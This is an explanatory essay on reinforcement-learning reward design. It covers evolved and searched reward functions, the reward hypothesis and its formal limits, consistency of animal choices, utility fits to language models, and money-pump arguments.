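The reward favoured finishing the task. The best policies that Metoyer found pressed the reset once or twice and then went to the goal, for a return of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7, and their actions stayed close to random. A likely reason is that resetting the needs also removed the hints. Picking up the key normally relieves a need of 0.5 and so earns 0.25, but just after a reset it earns almost nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no hints solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with hints and a reset solved it in only 1 of 20 under the same conditions.

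Penalizing each reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, 3 of 20 agents learned the task. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 learned it, though more slowly than agents that could not reset.

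## Can evolution or automated search find a better reward than the goal itself?

Metoyer's agents did better with extra rewards for picking up a key and opening doors, but a person had to think of those rewards. Evolution produced hunger without anyone designing it, and since about 1990 researchers have tried to find rewards in a similar way. They give different reward functions to otherwise similar learners and keep the functions whose learners do best at a separate goal, such as surviving or eating.

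### An inherited sense of what is good

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let simulated creatures inherit a judgement of which situations are good and then learn from it. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the design. The creatures move about a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each has two neural networks, which are formulas with adjustable weights that turn a description of the situation into an output. The evaluation network rates how good the situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses a direction to move, and its weights change with experience. The reward at each step is

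*r* = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

and learning makes a move more likely if it led to an improvement. Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the fall in drive, has the same form, but here nobody tells the creatures what to value. A creature that rates being near predators highly will learn to approach them, and they will eat it.

Creatures that collect enough energy reproduce, either by copying their genes with random mutations or by combining their genes with a neighbour's. The genes specify the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network. Ackley and Littman measured how long populations survived. Populations with both evolution and learning survived longest, those with learning alone survived nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

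In the populations with both, nearly all creatures at first had similar genes for rating food as good, while their inborn tendencies to approach it varied. Later, the tendencies were similar and the evaluations varied. Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals once had to learn becomes inborn over generations. Once the creatures approached food from birth, a mutation that spoiled their evaluation of food no longer did much harm.

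The original study reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt its simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
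| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Random networks that never change | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution alone did worse than random movement, but it had only 2,000 steps, and Ackley and Littman had reported effects that appeared only after more than three million. The new results are also only weak evidence that inherited evaluations help. The learning-only populations inherited nothing, and adding inheritance to learning gained just 60 steps. Some of that gain may have come from starting behaviour, which was inherited along with the evaluation. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules added more, 202 steps.

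### Inaccurate evaluations that help

An evolved evaluation can be useful without being accurate. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) simulated agents in tiny worlds with 16 situations, each of which added 1, 0 or −1 to fitness. In the world where learning helped most, one kind of agent evolved evaluations that correlated only at about 0.7 with the true fitness values.

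One of these agents rated situation 14 highly, although reaching it added nothing to fitness. From situation 12, two of the four actions led to a loss of 1, and none led to a gain. Because the agent rated situation 14 highly, it learned to go there and avoid the loss. From situation 14, it could reach a situation worth 1 in a single step. The evaluation thus supplied part of the value function that the agent would otherwise have had to learn.

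This did not happen in two worlds with less regular rules, where the correlation for the same kind of agent reached only about 0.25 and 0.4. Some agents of another kind did better with inborn behaviour alone, because learning from a poor evaluation made them worse.

### Defining the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this kind of search a general definition. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner attains the highest expected fitness across a range of environments:

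optimal reward = the *r* in *R* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *R* is the set of reward functions that the search considers.
- *h* is the history of one lifetime, in which a particular learner uses the reward function *r* in an environment drawn at random.
- *F* gives each history a fitness score, such as the number of meals eaten.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime.

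The learner learns only from *r*, and the experimenters use *F* afterwards to compare reward functions. *R* includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards the learner whenever its fitness rises, so the optimal reward in *R* cannot do worse than this one by definition. Only experiments can show whether it does better, and by how much.

### A penalty for thirst

Their first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. Eating relieved hunger for one step and added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

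The agents lived for 75,000 steps. They used Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated return for every action in every situation. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

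Among hungry agents, being thirsty costs an extra 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. (The figures for agents that are not hungry matter less to the comparison, because an agent is in that condition only briefly after each meal.)

An agent rewarded only for eating has trouble learning that drinking helps. Suppose the food is eight steps from the water. An agent that drinks and then walks straight to the food can still eat on arrival only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. An untrained agent that wanders on the way will succeed less often, so it gets little evidence that drinking helps. The thirst penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately, before the agent has found any food.

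Fitness also depended on the size of the penalty, peaking sharply at 0.04. With the winning values, a meal is worth at least 0.51 more than being hungry and not thirsty, which offsets the penalty for nearly 13 thirsty steps. If the penalty were 0.4 and nothing else changed, the same meal would offset only one. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

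The small penalty for hunger also helped agents explore. Their estimates started near zero, so an action tried without finding food soon had a negative estimate, and untried actions looked better. Fitness-based rewards that were positive for meals and zero otherwise lacked this effect and did very poorly.

### Opening boxes before they contain food

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes, again in corners that differed between environments. After opening a box, an agent had only the next step to eat the food inside before it escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half.

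The search covered 54,000 reward functions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the full values of the winners:

| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten | One open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
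| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food came late, an agent could earn no positive reward for the first 10,000 steps. But opening a box reduced its loss for that step from 0.05 to 0.01, so while the boxes were still empty, it learned where they were and how to open them. When the food appeared, it immediately began eating at close to its full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

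Agents with the winning reward ran back and forth between the boxes to eat, because an open box took ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other one usually took fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

In both experiments, facts that hold in every environment can shape the reward the agent inherits, such as that water makes eating possible or that food is in boxes. The corners vary between environments, so the agent has to learn them during its life and store them in its estimates of return.

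Opening empty boxes looks like play. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new place. Under Hull's theory, these animals must have learned that exploring leads to food or relief. But children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with food also loses its appeal when the food stops coming, while exploring stays appealing. Singh and his co-authors conclude that curiosity is as inborn as hunger, and that the two differ only in how directly they serve reproduction.

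### Why the true goal can be a poor teacher

A lasting reward for opening boxes can change which policy is best, unlike hand-written hints based on a potential. It still helps when the agent would never have found the best policy for the true goal, because its life is too short or its memory or foresight is too limited.

The clearest example is a simulated bird that hunts for worms. Three corridors each have a place at the end where a worm can appear. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, but the bird can't see it until it stands on the same square. The bird plans carefully from what it has learned about the world, but it can't keep track of which corridors it has already checked. Singh and colleagues searched for a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty:

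reward = *a* × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same situation. The best values were *a* = 0.147 and *b* = 0.989. Repeating a move after 20 steps therefore earned 0.989 × 0.95 = 0.94, more than six times the reward for eating a worm.

Over 10,000 steps, birds with the novelty reward ate 409 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one. A bird rewarded only for eating expected to find more worms wherever it had found one, so it got stuck and stopped searching. The novelty reward kept birds moving through all the corridors.

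Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this bird with one that remembered which corridors it had checked. In runs of 200,000 steps, the bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step when rewarded only for eating, while the forgetful bird ate 0.075 with the best reward. The novelty reward made up for much of the forgetful bird's poor memory, but not all of it.

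They also tested limited foresight by letting the bird always see the worm but plan only a certain number of steps ahead. If the worm is five steps away and the bird plans three steps ahead, a reward for eating makes every move look equally good. A novelty reward at least gives the bird a reason to search systematically. At some planning depths, the best reward helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

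At a depth of eight or more, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the advantage disappeared and no reward could do better than rewarding the bird for eating. Sorg and colleagues expect that, in general, an agent with no limits on memory or computing would need only the true goal. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's account of appetites.

### What the searches took for granted

In these experiments, people chose what the reward could depend on, whereas nobody made that choice for evolution. The experimenters included thirst, the state of the boxes or novelty because they suspected that these would help, and the search then found how much to reward each. It could not have discovered a reward for novelty if nobody had included a measure of it.

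The search was also close to exhaustive. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 sampled environments for 20,000 steps each takes 216 billion steps, before counting the different settings of the learning method. Adding features to the reward multiplies the number of combinations. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a method that needs less computation. It gradually adjusts the reward during an agent's life, in whichever direction improves the agent's results by the designer's standard. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that evolved rewards for Atari games and simulated robots as short formulas, so that people could read what the search had found.

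Finally, the experimenters chose the fitness function. They counted meals, but could have counted offspring or years of life. If a designer's measure of success is wrong, a better search will find a reward that leads to higher scores on that measure.

### Birth and death instead of a score

Some simulations, such as Ackley and Littman's, let agents reproduce and die instead of assigning them a fitness score. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, let agents decide when to mate. When the agents learned from rewards based on energy, they lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Adding an always-positive reward for mating solved the problem. Energy is a good proxy for survival, but an agent rewarded only for energy has no reason to spend any on offspring.

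In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let rewards evolve. Agents with more energy live longer and have more children, who inherit their parent's reward function with mutations. Starting from random values, the populations evolved positive rewards for food. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, as one would expect when moving uses energy, and strongly positive in others, which made agents wastefully active. Selection without a designer can therefore also produce rewards that look far from ideal.

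Without a score, it is also less clear what "better" means. Out of Control's *Artificial Evolution* recounts how Ackley edited the genes of his evolved creatures so that they could use resources they had overlooked. The edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their populations were smaller and always in danger of dying out. The anecdote has no published figures, but it resembles the forest in which taller trees outcompete shorter ones while the whole forest does worse.

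Another approach is to reward reproductive success directly. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent at every step for each living agent that shares its genes, in proportion to their similarity. A parent with two living children, each with a similarity of 0.5, would receive 1 for itself and 0.5 for each child, or 2 per step. A second version rewards only changes in this total, so a child's birth adds 0.5 and its death subtracts 0.5. Without discounting, a child that lives for ten steps and then dies adds 5 to the parent's return in the first version and nothing in the second.

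*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues for such rewards because evolving a reward function is slow. Each candidate has to guide a whole lifetime of learning before anyone can judge it. A reward that already matches fitness removes the need for this search, but an agent may not be able to learn from it. The bird that ate one worm could not learn to obtain its reward, even though that reward matched its fitness exactly.

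### Language models and discovered learning rules

Language models have made the search for rewards much more practical, because they can propose sensible candidates instead of trying every combination. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 reads the code of the robot's simulated world and writes several candidates. Eureka trains a robot with each one, gives GPT-4 the results, and prompts it to write improved versions. Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Some of its best rewards correlated little with the experts' rewards.

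People still supplied the measure of success for each task, which serves as *F* in Singh's definition. Eureka also tests its candidates in simulation, where a robot can fall over thousands of times with little consequence.

Researchers can also keep the reward and search for a better way of learning from it. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including Singh, published a learning rule that a computer discovered from the experience of many agents in many environments. The rule determines how an agent updates its policy and predictions after each experience, and the search adjusted it so that agents using it earned more reward. The rule outperformed all existing rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading methods on tests not used to discover it.

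If Sorg and colleagues are right, agents that learn better should gain less from rewards that differ from the true goal. One could test this by giving the agent in the food-and-water world a better learning rule and checking whether a penalty for thirst still helps it eat more.

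## Can one number capture everything an agent wants?

In the searches for better rewards, experimenters expressed the true goal as a single score, such as the number of meals eaten. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that this is always possible. It states that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

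### Is reward enough for intelligence?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can express. In *Reward is enough*, they argue that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise from maximising a reward, and that almost any reward will do if the world is rich enough. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep its hunger low, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Even one point for each round pebble collected might be enough, because an agent that pursued this reward effectively would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company.

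Their evidence includes AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every earlier move. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. It learned quite different skills in chess with the same method.

Part of the claim is true almost by definition, because an agent that maximises reward in a world where doing so requires memory must have a memory. It is much less certain that a learner could acquire such abilities from the reward. Silver and his co-authors don't guarantee how fast this would happen. Learning can fail badly, as it did for the simulated bird that earned reward only for eating and hardly ever ate. Today's language models don't provide a clean test of the claim, since they learn to predict human text before they learn from rewards.

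Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one number is too few. They argue that animals have several separate objectives, such as food, water, company, sex and the avoidance of pain. The brain may compare these on a common scale, but how much each one counts changes with the animal's condition. They also object to the suggestion by Silver and his co-authors that a designer could add the objectives up with fixed weights.

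Fixed weights can rank outcomes wrongly when an agent needs several things at once. Suppose a squirrel can end the day with 10 units of food and no water, 10 of water and no food, or 4 of each. If food has weight *w* and water 1 − *w*, these outcomes score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the balanced outcome never scores highest, even if the squirrel needs both food and water to live.

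But a single number need not be a weighted sum. In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, with setpoints of 10 for both, the drive is 10 after either lopsided day and √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 after the balanced one. The squirrel would choose the balanced day because its drive is lower, and would still be following one number. The reward only has to depend on the levels in its body. This also answers another of Vamplew's arguments, that an animal must respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours. One number can rise steeply with an injury and slowly with an empty stomach.

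Their practical arguments for keeping objectives separate are better. An agent that learns about food and water separately can change its behaviour immediately when their relative importance changes, whereas an agent that has learned only from their combined reward has to learn again. Separate objectives also make it easier to find out which trade-off led to a bad decision.

### When preferences fit into a reward

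Bowling and colleagues settled a precise version of the reward hypothesis by proving exactly which preferences a reward can express. They start from the four utility axioms, applied to histories. If preferences satisfy these axioms, every history has a utility, and we can set the reward at each step to the utility that step added, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. For example, if a morning's foraging has a utility of 3 and one more meal raises it to 5, the reward for the meal is 2.

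Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For a Markov reward to capture an agent's preferences, they must also satisfy a fifth axiom, about time. Under this axiom, putting a given step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, whichever two futures they are.

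Take a junco that may spend the afternoon in a rich wood, with utility 10, or a poor one, with utility 4. Before either, it may have to make a cold flight, which has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9. The rich afternoon is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the poor one −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, which is nine tenths of what it was. In general, for a step *t* followed by a future *h*,

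*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *r* is the reward and γ is the discount factor, which may differ from step to step. For example, γ could be lower for a flight past a hawk's nest.

The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. When the factor is 1, it can be stated as a coin toss. The bird goes to the rich wood on heads and the poor one on tails, and on one of these outcomes it must make the cold flight first. The axiom requires the bird not to care whether the flight comes with heads or tails. Either way, it has an even chance of each wood and an even chance of the flight. In the example, both arrangements have an expected utility of 6.5.

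By the theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, together with a discount factor for each step, gives the same ranking of all options. So discounting is part of the preference, and the designer can't choose it separately.

A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a bird prefers berries after a meal of seeds, and seeds after a meal of berries. Changing the earlier meal reverses the bird's ranking of the two futures, but multiplying the difference between their values by a number between 0 and 1 can't reverse the ranking.

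### Goals that a one-step reward misses

Designers can run into the same problem with simple tasks. Suppose a guard robot walks back and forth between two rooms. In each room, it can check the window (action 1) or walk past it (action 2), and its designer wants it to check at least one window per round. Three of its four policies are acceptable: checking both windows, only the left one, or only the right one.

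Suppose that some reward function makes all three equally good. Checking both windows and checking only the left one differ only in what the robot does in the right-hand room, so checking and not checking must earn the same there. The same reasoning applies to the left-hand room. A robot that never checks a window would then do just as well as the others. Abel and colleagues gave this counterexample, with two states and two actions, to show that a Markov reward cannot always make all the acceptable policies, and no others, optimal.

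They also considered a weaker standard, in which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable ones may score differently from each other. Giving one point for each check meets this standard, because the acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1 per round and the unacceptable one scores 0. But no reward function meets it if the designer wants exactly one window checked, to save the battery. Together, the two acceptable policies then take each action in each room once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total score under any reward function, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

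Memory solves this problem. If the robot can observe what it did in the last room, the designer can reward it for doing the opposite in the next. A reward can also express "always move in the same direction", another task from Abel and colleagues, once the robot can observe its last move. Bowling and colleagues classify such cases as failures of the fifth axiom, and defenders of the reward hypothesis can fairly say that the designer left something relevant out of the agent's observations. But each yes-or-no fact the robot remembers doubles the number of situations it has to learn about, so remembering twenty multiplies that number by about a million.

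Goals with a limit on risk fail for a different reason. They can violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. Suppose a bird wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 5%. It can forage in cover, for 4 seeds and no risk, or in the open, for 10 seeds and an 8% risk. The open field exceeds the limit, so the bird prefers cover. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the bird forages or stays at home, with no food and no risk. Choosing cover then gives an average of 2 seeds, while choosing the open field gives an average of 5 seeds and a 4% risk. That risk is within the limit, so the bird now prefers the open field.

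One answer is to restate the goal with a penalty for death, measured in seeds. If the penalty is more than 75 seeds, the bird prefers cover with or without the coin toss, because at 75 the open field scores 10 − 0.08 × 75 = 4, the same as cover. This restores independence, but it can't reproduce the effect of a limit on risk. Under the limit, the bird would do best to forage in the open with probability 5/8, which gives a risk of exactly 5% and an average of 7.75 seeds. No penalty makes this policy better than the alternatives. The bird should always choose the open field if the penalty is below 75 seeds and always choose cover if it is above 75, while at exactly 75 every mixture scores the same. The right penalty would also be different in another wood.

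Defenders can instead apply the limit to each outing and record the risk the bird has taken so far. Any history that includes a trip to the open field then breaks the rule, even if a coin toss decided the trip. This rule satisfies independence, and a Markov reward with memory can express it. It also seems closer to what most people would want from a limit on risk. A bird that has just won the toss is about to run a risk of 8%, and the field is no safer because the bird might have stayed at home. But someone in charge of a large flock may want to limit average deaths, and the restated limit is wrong for that goal.

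Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single Markov reward correctly ranks all policies for an agent with several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Most other ways of combining the rewards, such as judging a policy by its worst score or requiring one score to reach a threshold, therefore have no equivalent Markov reward. A Markov reward also generally cannot express risk aversion about the total reward, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0.

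These results assume that the set of states is fixed, so the designer can't add a record of past rewards like the one in the squirrel's body. They also assume that the reward has to rank all policies, not just pick out the best one. If the designer only needs one particular policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, the designer can always get this result by rewarding the agent for taking those actions. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters in practice.

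Some goals depend on what an agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start. Two robots may follow the same path when only one could have turned back. A designer who knows which squares have no way back can penalise entering them, but would have to identify those squares again for every new building.

Some goals may be impossible to rank against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) highlights the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one option in every pair or be indifferent between them. People may be unable to say whether happiness matters more than justice, or a walk on the beach more than breakfast. Someone who was indifferent would choose the walk if it came with a dollar, but someone who couldn't compare the two might still be unable to choose. A designer who writes a reward function has to settle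 all such comparisons, even those nobody has an opinion about.

### How consistently do animals choose?

If animals follow a single scale of value, their choices should be transitive, and adding a worse option shouldn't change their preference between two others. Grey jays chose intransitively in an experiment that offered them one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube, two at 42 centimetres or three at 56 centimetres. Every bird preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes how honeybees also chose intransitively among artificial flowers that ranged from short with weak sugar water to long with strong.

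A simple rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose a bee ignores small differences in flower length but not large ones. It chooses the sweeter flower when comparing neighbours in the series, but the shorter one when comparing the two extremes.

Many animals fail the second test. Shafir, Waite and Smith found that adding an option changed honeybees' and gray jays' preferences between the original two (*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*). Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found the same effect in a slime mould, a single-celled organism that avoids light. They offered it a choice between food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and food with 5% in bright light, Discover magazine reported. When the slime moulds had been starving, adding a third food that they liked even less made them choose their favourite much more often, according to Scientific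 American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*. However, *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of house-hunting ants were immune to such effects in some situations.

Animals' choices are often consistent, however. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses that found relatively few violations of transitivity. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, found no general intransitivity in starlings, although a third option strengthened their preference for their favourite. Male fruit flies choosing between females from ten inbred strains ranked all ten without a cycle.

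Studies of the nematode worm *C. elegans* have found both consistent and inconsistent preferences. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose as if they were maximising a utility function, even when the amounts of food vary as well as the kinds. This is a harder test than comparing pairs, which can't show whether an animal prefers more to less. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a full cycle among three smells. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers had searched for doses that would produce this reliably, so the study shows that such cycles can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

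Some apparent cycles may reflect indifference. If an animal chooses at random within each pair of three foods, two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, so it will look intransitive a quarter of the time. This may help explain why the monkeys in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* chose more consistently when hungry, and sometimes in cycles when full. Indifference can't explain the jays' choices, because every bird chose the same way.

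### Changes of state and clues about the future

Animals have to learn about their options by trying them, which may leave them hungrier in one condition than in another. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether this could produce false signs of irrationality. Their starlings chose between five units of food after 10 seconds and two units after 4 seconds. The experimenters then added a worse option, which was five units after 20 seconds in one condition and one unit after 4 seconds in the other.

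The first of these extra options supplied far more food over a session than the second. When the experimenters didn't correct for this difference, the birds tended to prefer the larger meal more strongly in the condition that left them with less food, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). When they made up the difference with extra feeding, the effect disappeared. Extra feeding alone, without any third option, also produced the effect (*p* < 0.01). So the third option seems to have affected the starlings' choices by changing how hungry they were. Each group had only six birds, but the three results are consistent with one another. The jays' pairs of options also differed in how many raisins they supplied, so hunger, or the size of a bird's store, could have influenced their choices as well.

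In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer used a mathematical model to show that an animal's choices can form a cycle even though each choice maximises the animal's fitness, if the options available now affect what it can expect later. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed the same for animals that maximise their rate of food intake. Current options can affect what an animal should expect because one may soon disappear, a better one may soon return, and the food in view can be a clue to how much there will be in the near future.

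A bird that eats three kinds of insect illustrates the point:

| Prey | Energy | Time to eat | Net value in a poor wood | Net value in a rich wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 10 units | 10 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| Caterpillar | 6 units | 4 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| Fly | 3 units | 2 minutes | 2 | 1 |

The net value is the energy minus what the bird could have gained elsewhere in the same time, which is 0.5 units a minute in a poor wood and 1 unit a minute in a rich one. Suppose flies live only in rich woods. A bird that sees a beetle and a caterpillar, but no flies, assumes the wood is poor and eats the beetle. If it sees a caterpillar and a fly, it knows the wood is rich and eats the caterpillar. If it sees a fly and a beetle, it eats the fly. It prefers beetle to caterpillar, caterpillar to fly, and fly to beetle, and each choice is the best one. Adding a fly to the first pair would also make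 it switch from the beetle to the caterpillar, although it wouldn't eat the fly.

The bird's goal is always energy per minute. Its choices look inconsistent only to an observer who treats "beetle" as the same outcome in every wood. This reply shows that inconsistent choices need not reduce fitness, but it doesn't show that any particular animal's choices were of this kind. To test it with the jays, one would have to show that a tube with three raisins gave them information about the raisins to come.

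### One learner or several?

An agent with a single scale of value may still do better by learning about each of its needs separately. Zack Dulberg and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*. Their simulated agents moved through a world with several resources and, like Keramati and Gutkin's animals, had to keep several internal levels near their setpoints. One kind of agent learned from a single reward that combined all its needs, while the other had a separate learner for each need. Each learner estimated how well each action would serve its need, and the agent took the action with the highest total.

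The agents with separate learners kept their levels closer to the setpoints than the agents with a single reward did. They also coped better when the resources moved, and their advantage grew with the number of needs. They explored without extra reward for novelty. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the results partly to this exploration and partly to each learner's simpler task. A learner responsible for water can ignore where the food is, while an agent with a single reward has to learn the value of every combination of hunger, thirst and place.

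This supports Vamplew's practical arguments, but it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. The agents with separate learners still chose actions by comparing a single number, the total of the learners' estimates. Their advantage was in how they learned, not in which goals they could have. Adding the estimates can also lead to mistakes, because each learner estimates future reward as though it alone would choose the later actions. A learner for water may give a high value to a path to the lake even if the food learner's estimates will make the agent turn back halfway.

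### Do language models have a utility function?

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied consistency tests to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked each model again and again which of two outcomes it preferred, with outcomes that ranged from gifts of money to the saving of lives. Then they fitted a utility to every outcome, with some random variation, so that

P(model prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

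Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance around it, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If A's average utility is 1, the other outcome's is 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time. If a model's choices were cyclical or arbitrary, no set of utilities would fit them well.

The fit improved with the models' general ability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model would normally say, if asked directly, that all lives have equal worth.

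Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantially different answers to political questions when they could reply freely instead of picking from a list, and that rewording a question could also change the answer. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported similar instability in 2025, in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They re-examined the comparison of lives and found that forcing the model to choose one side had shaped the result, because a model often says it values both equally when that answer is allowed.

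Mazeika and colleagues had guarded against one such problem by asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. But averaging can't correct for a feature that all the questions share, such as the requirement to choose. The low number of cycles is good evidence that large models answer one kind of question consistently, but weaker evidence that the same utilities would predict their answers to other kinds of question or what they do during a task.

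One could reply, as with the starlings, that the wording of a question changes the model's state, and include the wording in the outcome. This would preserve the utility function but give up the prediction that made it interesting. Experimenters could predict the change in the starlings' preference by measuring how much they had eaten, but nobody has a comparable measure for the effect of a prompt.

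### Can someone always exploit an inconsistent agent?

Many writers on decision theory and AI argue that capable agents will come to have a utility function, because agents without one lose out. The standard argument is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with B, a trader who has A and C can swap it A for B, then C for A, then B for C. The agent then has B again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Similar arguments exist for the other axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky used them in a 2017 essay to argue that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit a utility function must be wasting something it values.

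The money pump works only if the trader knows the agent's preferences and the agent keeps accepting offers. An agent that foresaw the loss might refuse the first trade. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that foresight doesn't always help. He designed a sequence of offers in which an agent with cyclical preferences reasons backwards from the last offer, correctly predicts its own later choices, and still ends up paying. Rabinowicz assumes that the agent ignores its past and decides only by what lies ahead. An agent that could commit to a plan at the start and keep to it would avoid the loss.

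A cycle in an animal's choices doesn't always make it exploitable either. If someone offered all three insects in turn to the bird in the rich wood, the bird would know from seeing the fly that it was in the rich wood. It would choose the caterpillar and refuse to trade it for either of the others. The money pump works only on an agent whose choices still form a cycle when all the options are in view.

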